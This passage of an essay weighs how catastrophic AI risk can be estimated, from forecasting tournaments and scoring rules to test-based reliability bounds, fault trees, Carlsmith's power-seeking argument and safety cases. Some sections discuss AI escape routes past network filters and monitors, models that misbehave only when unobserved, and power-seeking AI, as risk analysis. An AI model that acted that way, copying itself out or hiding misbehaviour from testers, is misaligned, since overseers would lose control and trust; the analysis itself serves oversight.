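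The format may also have been to blame. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, participants recalled waiting more than a week for replies, and one described his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. But the institute got a similar result with a more intensive method, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI and others sceptical of the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions with answers due by 2030 that would most change their minds. Neither group moved far towards the other, and they expected one of the best questions they found to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

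### The first results

By September 2025, the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
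| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If we treat them as a single surprise, the results favour the experts by only about 2 to 1 or 4 to 1.

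The experts' advantage didn't extend to green technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that always predicts no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The same rule would also be right about human extinction every time until extinction happened. A good score on questions like these is therefore weak evidence that someone can tell a small risk from a negligible one.

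The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and the probabilities of extinction they gave. Short-range skill may still be relevant, because 38 questions may be too few to separate skill from luck, and the participants' scores were fairly close together. People who disagreed about extinction had also agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-range questions, so the outcomes of those questions can tell us little about which of them to trust.

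### Underestimating AI

Good forecasters also underestimated AI outside the tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Results on tests such as MATH were at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters still predicted scores that were too low.

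The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it surveys regularly. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* offers two explanations for forecasters' errors about AI. Their method may be sound, but because AI's abilities tend to improve together, one large mistake may have affected their answers to many questions. Or the method may be wrong for this subject. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for the present case. People who reason from one big idea usually do worse, but in AI the idea that more computation produces better models has worked very well. If the usual method is wrong for AI, a strong record on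 elections could even be a reason to doubt a forecaster's AI predictions, because the forecaster will probably use the same method for both.

Forecasters can also overestimate the speed of AI progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the measures it could quantify had been very roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. This result covers only one scenario, graded by the people who wrote it. A few months later the group moved its forecasts earlier again.

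People who underestimate AI progress don't necessarily underestimate its danger to the same degree. Suppose a superforecaster's 0.38% combines a 25% chance that anyone builds powerful AI this century with a 1.5% chance that such AI would then cause extinction. If that person became certain that powerful AI was coming, their estimate would rise to about 1.5%, half the AI experts' median. The remaining disagreement would be about how powerful AI would behave, and predicting benchmark scores doesn't give anyone a record on that.

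### How many forecasts would reveal an exaggerator

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that exaggeration of tiny risks is "empirically undetectable", even in a very long forecasting record. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% when the true probability is lower. They estimate that we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F would have the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

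These estimates of scale leave out constant factors. With the constants included, the same assumptions give about two billion and two trillion. But Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that F and G answer different questions, so chance affects each forecaster's score separately, and detecting G's small error takes an enormous number of questions.

A tournament can avoid this by asking both forecasters the same questions. Whenever the true probability is at least 1%, F and G give the same answer and get the same score, so luck on those questions can't put one ahead of the other. The calculation below keeps all of Narayanan and Kapoor's other assumptions and treats the events as independent, but it is not theirs.

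Let ε be the lowest probability G will report, here 0.01. For an event whose true probability p is below ε, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic rule is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

When p and ε are small, this is close to p ln(p/ε) + ε − p. Its average for values of p spread evenly between 0 and ε is ε/4. Only a fraction ε of events are this rare, so F's average advantage per question is ε²/4.

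F can still fall behind by bad luck, because G gets a better score whenever one of these rare events happens. The variance of the difference between their scores on a rare event is approximately the average of p(ln(p/ε))², which is also ε/4. Over all the questions, the variance is therefore about ε²/4 per question. After N questions, F's expected lead is Nε²/4, with a standard deviation of ε√N/2. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

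ε√N/2 = 1.645, or N ≈ 10.8/ε²

For ε = 0.01, N is about 108,000 questions. If the organisers choose only events with true probabilities below 1%, every question is useful, and N falls to 10.8/ε, or about 1,080. The same method gives about 81,000 questions for the Brier score if the probabilities range from 0 to 1.

The figure of 1,080 is slightly too low because the calculation uses a normal distribution, which is less accurate when only about five of those events would happen. A more exact calculation gives F a 93% chance of leading after 1,080 questions, and reaching 95% takes about 1,400. The figure of 108,000 rises to about 140,000 for the same reason.

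A gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare a forecaster who says 1% with one who says one in a million. Suppose both give those probabilities for 300 independent events and none of the events happens. Someone who initially trusted the two forecasters equally should now favour the one who gave the lower figure by about 20 to 1, because the chance of no events is about 0.05 (0.99^300) at 1% each and almost 1 at one in a million each.

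Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinitely bad score if it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages forecasters who are unsure to report the higher end of their range. But under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note. If someone thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the average is about 0.5%, which is much closer to 1% but is also the right figure for calculating an expected loss.

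### Whether skill at rare events transfers

Passing a test of 1,400 rare events would show that a forecaster doesn't exaggerate the probabilities of events like those in the test. Organisers would probably choose events with known frequencies, such as large earthquakes in particular regions, because they need some way to tell that the events are rare. A forecaster could then do well by looking up the frequencies and adjusting them sensibly, but there is no frequency to look up for extinction from AI.

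Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone who is very good at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The election record wouldn't make us expect aliens. It would be more useful if the forecaster had evidence about aliens, since some habits for weighing evidence, such as looking for contrary evidence, may help with any subject.

Forecasts of how the next AI model will behave in tests are more relevant here than earthquake forecasts, and they can be checked within months. Someone who had often correctly predicted the rate of unauthorised attacks by a new model would deserve some trust when forecasting the rate for the next one. Nobody yet has a record of predicting how well emulations of people turn out.

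Forecasters with excellent records also disagree with one another about AI. A commenter on the tournament results pointed out that Samotsvety, a prize-winning forecasting group, and Metaculus both gave higher probabilities of an AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster did. Their good records on other subjects give little help in choosing whose AI forecasts to follow.

### Forecasting smaller disasters

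The AI systems in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook forecast deaths, and financial losses starting at £1 billion. Harford reports that they put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

AI forecasters now have respectable records of their own. They have probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a company that builds AI forecasters. In September 2026, an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal competitions for the first time.

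AI forecasters can also answer far more questions than people can. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that developers can give an AI forecaster only the information available before a past event and ask it to predict what happened. If developers can be sure the AI didn't learn the answers in training, they could test it on 1,400 rare events without waiting years for the results.

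But AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. They may be worse at predicting what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy, which is what the government needs to know. When the institute tested them in about 2025 on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Its researchers now study forecasts of cause and effect with a computer strategy game because, unlike with a real country, they can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times.

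The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of smaller disasters from the panel's survey of May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens at all, the experts and superforecasters both gave a one in four chance of it happening by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, so we could start to check these forecasts fairly soon.

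Whether a smaller AI disaster happens by 2050 would tell us little about which group is right about extinction. In 2022 superforecasters gave extinction from AI a much lower probability than AI experts did, yet in 2026 they thought a smaller disaster slightly more likely than the experts did. If one happens by 2050, it will favour the superforecasters by only 70 to 62. The people who answered in 2026 weren't all the same as those in the 2022 tournament, but in general a small disaster helps us choose between two opinions about a large one only if the people who hold them also disagree about the small one.

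### Scoring forecasters against each other

The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they needed a way to grade long-range forecasts immediately. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed reciprocal scoring, in which organisers put skilled forecasters in separate panels and reward each person for predicting another panel's forecasts.

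If the other panel is trying hard to find the right probability, the best way to predict its answer may be to try just as hard. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring has worked in some practical settings. Forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, for example, were as good under reciprocal scoring as under traditional scoring. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people who predict others' forecasts well tend to do better on short-range questions, though it says there is limited evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to AI or to distant events.

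Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement whether or not the agreed figure is right. If everyone expects the others to say 3%, each person scores best by saying 3%, even if the evidence points to 0.01% or 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is likely with AI, because extra effort turns up little new evidence and forecasters can now look up the medians from 2022. A later tournament might therefore produce a narrower range of estimates only because people copied the earlier one.

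This weakness also affects one of the tournament's findings, that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction, while those most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. The less worried participants may have had better judgement, but the result could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do. Someone whose own estimate was close to the median would then have predicted the median well without any special insight.

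### What disagreement shows

AI researchers disagree as widely as the tournament's experts did. AI Impacts, a research group, ran the December 2024 survey that Hanania cites and published the results in 2026. The median answer for the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%, but some researchers answered 100%. Hanania advises that outsiders can usually trust experts when they agree, but AI researchers don't agree on this question.

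Some of the variation in such surveys comes from how the questions are framed. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The median date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Researchers also gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but 10% when the question specified that people would first fail to control the AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. Many researchers evidently had no settled figure and worked out an answer when they read the question.

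Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who are more worried may be more willing to answer surveys like this one. The same could be true of the tournament. About 42% of its experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI. One commenter reported that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Participants who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may reflect how dangerous people think the world is in general.

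When careful people disagree this much, at least some of them must be far from the probability the evidence best supports, and an outsider who picks one of their estimates at random should expect a large error. The best estimate may not lie in the middle. Agreement wouldn't guarantee accuracy either. The two groups' predictions for the price of hydrogen were only a dollar apart, and the actual price was higher than both.

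People who disagree about the overall risk may also agree about the risk in each scenario. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. If two people accept both figures and consider only those two cases, but one thinks rapid progress is 10% likely and the other thinks it is 90% likely, their overall estimates will be 2.8% and 9.2%. They disagree only about how fast AI will progress until 2030, and by then they will know which of them was closer.

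## Whether an estimate can be built from parts and tests

Aircraft and reactor engineers often have to put a probability on a failure that nobody has seen. They test the system, combine the failure rates of its parts, or calculate from a theory of how it works, rather than asking regulators to trust a forecaster's record. Other people can check this kind of work, and Narayanan and Kapoor find it missing from forecasts of extinction from AI.

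### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on each trial, and the trials don't affect one another. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below

3/n

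The 0.3% bound for an emulation that makes no escape attempts in 1,000 runs comes from this rule. To show that a rate is below one in a billion, testers need about three billion trials without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, they note, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The requirement left out software faults, but they think it unreasonable to exempt software when the rest of the aircraft has to meet a numerical target. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that software meets this target would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

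Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which researchers had removed faults from a program one at a time. They estimated that the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, and that the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to find.

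AI developers can test faster than this by running many copies of a model at once. A million copies could complete three billion one-hour tasks in about four months. But the 3/n rule also requires that the tests resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure. If they notice only one failure in ten, a clean record bounds the rate of noticed failures at 3/n and the rate of all failures at 30/n. If a model misbehaves only when nobody can catch it, a clean record sets no useful bound on how often it misbehaves.

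Littlewood and Strigini also ask what someone with no prior opinion should conclude from a clean record. On their way of representing ignorance, after T hours without a failure the probability of another t hours without one is

T/(T + t)

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and we have no strong prior beliefs about it, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and only about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. Claiming much more requires strong prior beliefs about the system and a justification for them. A system that hasn't been built has no operating record, so any estimate of its reliability depends entirely on such beliefs.

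### Adding a limited claim to the tests

Conservative Bayesian inference uses such beliefs without requiring the assessor to specify more than they can justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars. An assessor may be able to justify being 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible range of rates. If the assessor invents the missing probabilities, they can determine the answer, especially when the tests produce few failures or none. The conservative method considers every distribution that fits the limited claim, updates each one on the test results, and gives the least favourable answer. It works like a credal set combined with a maximin rule.

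Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and suppose the aim is to show that the rate is no higher than some larger figure p. After n trials without a failure, the least favourable distribution puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. The lowest probability that the system meets the target is then

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the target is at most one failure in 10,000 trials, and the assessor starts out 90% confident that the rate is at most one in 100,000. With the conservative Bayesian method, about 8,300 failure-free trials raise the probability that the system meets the target to 95%. The 3/n rule requires 30,000. If the assessor starts out only 50% confident, the Bayesian method requires about 32,700. The Bayesian 95% is the probability that the system meets the target, whereas the 95% in the 3/n rule means that a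 system worse than the target would have less than a 5% chance of completing the trials without a failure.

Cautious assumptions can greatly increase the amount of testing needed to support an estimate. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how many failure-free trials would justify about a 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 tasks. Someone who initially treats every failure rate as equally likely needs 4,602. An assessor who commits to only a few features of that same opinion, and assumes the worst about the rest, needs 46,861. For some partly specified opinions, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure. Salako and Muhammad also cite work showing that small departures from independence between trials can change the results significantly. This matters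 for copies of one AI model, which are likely to fail in the same situations.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) shows the same trade-off. It suggests that the method could make testing self-driving cars feasible if people already have fairly high confidence in them. Zhao and colleagues would get some of that confidence from a simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop. The subsystem need not use machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Before a model exists, an AI developer could similarly verify a switch that will cut off its network access.

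Confidence in the model's own conduct is harder to justify. Littlewood and Strigini show how little a short record of success supports, which limits what a developer can infer from previous models. If someone starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed n times out of n, their probability that it will succeed next time should be (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten well-behaved models, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next one will misbehave. This calculation also assumes that the next model is similar to the others, but GPT-6 Astra's attack rate was nearly five times its predecessor's.

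### Fault trees

Engineers can sometimes estimate how likely a rare failure is from how often more common ones happen. In a fault tree, they start with the event they want to prevent and work backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. At an AND gate, all the failures below have to happen, and at an OR gate, any one of them is enough. An event tree runs the other way, from an initial fault to its possible consequences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors combined the two. The methods gained influence after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which involved interacting equipment failures and human errors that earlier analysis had struggled to predict.

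Suppose a developer wants to estimate the chance that a model will copy itself to an outside computer within a year. This happens only if the model attempts it and either a network filter and a monitor both fail or someone has left a server open. Suppose the chance of an attempt is 10%, the filter and the monitor each have a 1% chance of failing, and the chance of an open server is 0.1%. If the failures are independent, the route through the filter and monitor has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, and the route through the server has a probability of 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The developer should therefore deal with the server first, even if the 10% estimate is wrong, because the attempt is part of both routes.

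The answer depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. If a shared software error disables both the filter and the monitor 0.1% of the time, the chance that both fail rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%. Experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task suggest that shared failures are a realistic worry. Littlewood and Strigini report that using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because the same inputs were difficult for every version. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can confirm independence by experiment at the extremely low failure rates where it matters most.

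A developer can measure how often the filter and monitor fail before training a new model. But a filter that stops 99% of human attackers might be less effective against a more capable AI system, which could also learn from failed attempts. A fault tree shows where the probability of an attempt enters the calculation but doesn't supply it, and the 10% used here isn't based on any measurement. Reactor engineers know what each pump and valve is for and can test them separately. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no such blueprint, because a model's internal structure comes from training, not part-by-part design. For an emulation, the probability of an attempt would depend on the scanned person's record and on how much the copying had changed them.

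### Carlsmith's six steps

Before he estimated the probability of scheming, Joe Carlsmith used a similar method to estimate the probability of catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and assigns each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build capable AI systems that plan and pursue goals | 65% | 65% |
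| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

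Carlsmith later raised his total to about 10%. Small changes are enough to do this, since raising only the two 40% figures to 57% would double the total.

The multiplication is sound because the probability that two things both happen is always the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, whether or not they are independent. The usual objection is that people don't estimate the second probability as if the first thing had happened. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and gets a low overall probability because they haven't considered how much their estimates for the later steps would change if the earlier ones had happened.

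Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and a catastrophe requires three steps. If control is easy, each step has a 20% chance, and if it is hard, each has an 80% chance. The probability of catastrophe is the average of 0.2³ and 0.8³, which is 26%. Multiplying the overall probability of each step, 50%, gives only 12.5%, because it ignores how the steps are related. Once the first step has happened, control is probably hard, so the second step has a probability of 68%. If that happens too, the third has a probability of about 76%.

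A single chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. People who avoid extreme answers may say 90% when they mean 99%, which over six steps lowers the combined probability from 94% to 53%. The same reluctance can raise the combined probability if someone says 10% for a step they should have put at 0.1%.

A small survey by Alex Bates gives some evidence about the size of the bias. He put a version of Carlsmith's steps to 42 people interested in AI risk, asking them to assume that human-level AI is invented. Multiplying their average answers gives an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe. When he asked for the same probability directly, the average was 23.2%. The bias seems modest in this group, unless the direct answers were too high.

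Dividing the question into steps also helped show where people disagreed. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts were more worried than the group as a whole, mainly because they gave a higher probability that a misbehaving system would disempower humanity (76%, compared with 57% for all respondents). But knowing where people disagree doesn't give them better evidence for their estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor could object that Carlsmith replaced one unsupported number with six.

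### Bates's 1.6%

Bates's own estimate was much lower than either average. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, he argues that forecasters should treat each step as uncertain instead of using a single best estimate. He adapted a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. Their geometric mean was 1.6%.

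One low answer makes a total low, however high the other answers are, because no step can have a probability above 100%. Most of the totals are therefore small, but a few large ones raise the ordinary average to around 15%.

The arithmetic mean is the right average for calculating an expected loss. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The geometric mean is about 1.4%, but in 200 such cases, half at each risk level, we should expect about 20 catastrophes, or 10%. A government that used 1.4% would reject a precaution that removed the whole risk at a cost of 5% of the loss, even though the precaution would save twice its cost on average. Bates accepts that people can dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and says he would rather they looked at the whole spread of results.

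The spread matters if we can find out more. In this example, the catastrophe would cost 100, and taking the precaution without further research costs 5. If research could show which risk is real, the government would pay 5 in the dangerous case and accept an expected loss of 0.1 in the other, for an average of 2.55, so the research is worth up to 2.45. This supports Bates's recommendation to spend more on finding out whether we face a high risk or a low one.

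His method also mixes answers from people who may hold different views of AI. Suppose one respondent says 90% for all six steps and another says 30%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 53% and 0.07%, which average about 27%. If a computer instead picks one of their answers at random for each step, the average result is only 4.7%. Bates acknowledges that correlations like this can break the method. His example is that emulation might be the best route to human-level AI, which would make the system easier to align because it would already have human values. Someone who gave a single probability for alignment would have to average over emulations and every other kind of AI.

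### Scenarios and underwriters

By late 2025, researchers were trying to make such estimates more systematic. Touzet and colleagues want developers to write out each route from a hazard to a harm and estimate its likelihood and severity, because measuring a model's capabilities identifies a source of risk but doesn't show how large the risk is. Where there are no data, they would ask experts about narrow steps. In one study they describe, Malcolm Murray showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could solve, then asked how likely attackers with that model would be to succeed at one stage of an attack. The answers are still judgements, but they concern an event that people might observe.

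Touzet and colleagues propose that independent experts audit developers' risk models and that regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They also found that none of the five industries they examined relies on probabilities alone. Airliners, for example, must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The United States Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, bases certification only on evidence from observations, measurements or tests. It doesn't accept probabilistic risk assessments, because nobody can verify them. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint, and the Navy acts on it without assuming that submarines are safe. However, the Navy can demand proof that a hull withstands a given pressure, while AI developers can't yet offer a comparable guarantee about how a model will behave.

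In "Dark Speculation", Carpenter and colleagues concentrate on harms that nobody has listed. They divide possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. Writing a scenario moves an event from the first group to the second, where underwriters can price it. In the simplest version of their model, catastrophes occur at random at an average rate, and the expected annual loss is that rate times the average loss per catastrophe. A disaster expected once in 200 years that would cost $20 billion adds $100 million to the expected annual loss, whereas an analyst who counted only past events would have added nothing for it.

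Their precedent is an American programme in which the government asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the quantity of explosive and the wind, and the insurers estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. But it tells them to assume that the bomb has gone off, so they don't have to estimate how likely that is. The programme is therefore better evidence that underwriters can estimate the losses from an unprecedented disaster than that they can estimate its probability. Underwriters also have to avoid counting the same disaster twice when scenarios overlap, and unawareness of other possibilities remains a problem however many scenarios people write.

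### When the argument may be wrong

All these methods can produce a very small number from an argument that contains a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including that possibility. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)

Suppose engineers calculate that the chance of disaster is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the overall chance of disaster, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The total is about 10,000 times the calculated figure, and making the calculation more precise would hardly change it.

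The result depends on the 1% chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and this is often the hardest number to justify. If that chance were one in a million instead, the second term would be one in a billion and the total would only double. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about mathematical proofs that software is correct. If we learn that a proof contains an error, we still don't know whether the software fails often or hardly ever. The speaker on the Large Hadron Collider reasoned in the same way, and Yudkowsky's objection to invented numbers applies to the 1% too.

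The formula can also lower an estimate. Someone might have an argument that AI is 90% likely to cause a catastrophe, but think the argument is only 50% likely to be sound. If they would put the risk at 2% were the argument unsound, their overall probability should be 46%.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists once had to judge whether a device nobody had built would destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller, who was helping to design the first atomic bomb, suggested that the explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released could heat more air and spread the reaction around the Earth. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen, and in 1946, a year after the first test, Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a report.

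The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. The physicists could estimate both rates without a bomb. Where they lacked measurements of how readily the nuclei react, they assumed values that made the reaction more likely to spread. They still found that the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature they considered. Comparing the two rates didn't give them a probability. To get one, they would have had to estimate the chance that they had made a mistake. They wrote in their report that further work was desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

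American scientists made such a mistake before the 1954 hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. A similar error in the earlier calculation would have mattered only if it had been large enough to reverse the comparison, which is why the pessimistic assumptions were valuable.

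People trying to predict how an unbuilt AI system will behave have no comparable theory. They don't know of two measurable quantities they could compare to show that a system can't turn on its makers, or what worst-case value to assume for a quantity they can't measure. Scaling laws let developers estimate how well a larger model will predict text, but not what it will try to do. The physics of a neuron is much better understood, but nobody can use it to derive a limit on how disloyal an emulated person could become. Without a theory that makes P(X | A) small, the formula for model error gives no reason to expect the total probability to be small.

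### What developers have to show in advance

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Its writers divide the main claim into smaller ones, give evidence for each, and consider what would defeat the argument, but they don't have to give a probability.

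Some researchers would attach probabilities to the claims in a safety case, but each claim in a long argument must then be very likely to be true. If a case depends on ten independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 90%. Touzet and colleagues also warn that a safety case doesn't replace a search for everything that could go wrong. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and suggests that they try to show it is unsafe.

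Nobody can test a finished model before its training run. A safety case written at that stage would have to rely on earlier models, small-scale experiments and the security of the computers used for training. Developers can test that security in advance, so they could probably argue more convincingly that a hostile model would not escape during training than that the model will not be hostile.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to requiring a number. Developers who sign it agree to model the most serious risks and to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. But they may express the estimate in words instead of as a percentage, and a regulator who reads only "unlikely" may be unable to tell whether the probability is above a precaution's break-even point. Developers must complete the full assessment before they put a model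 on the market, a deadline that usually falls after training.
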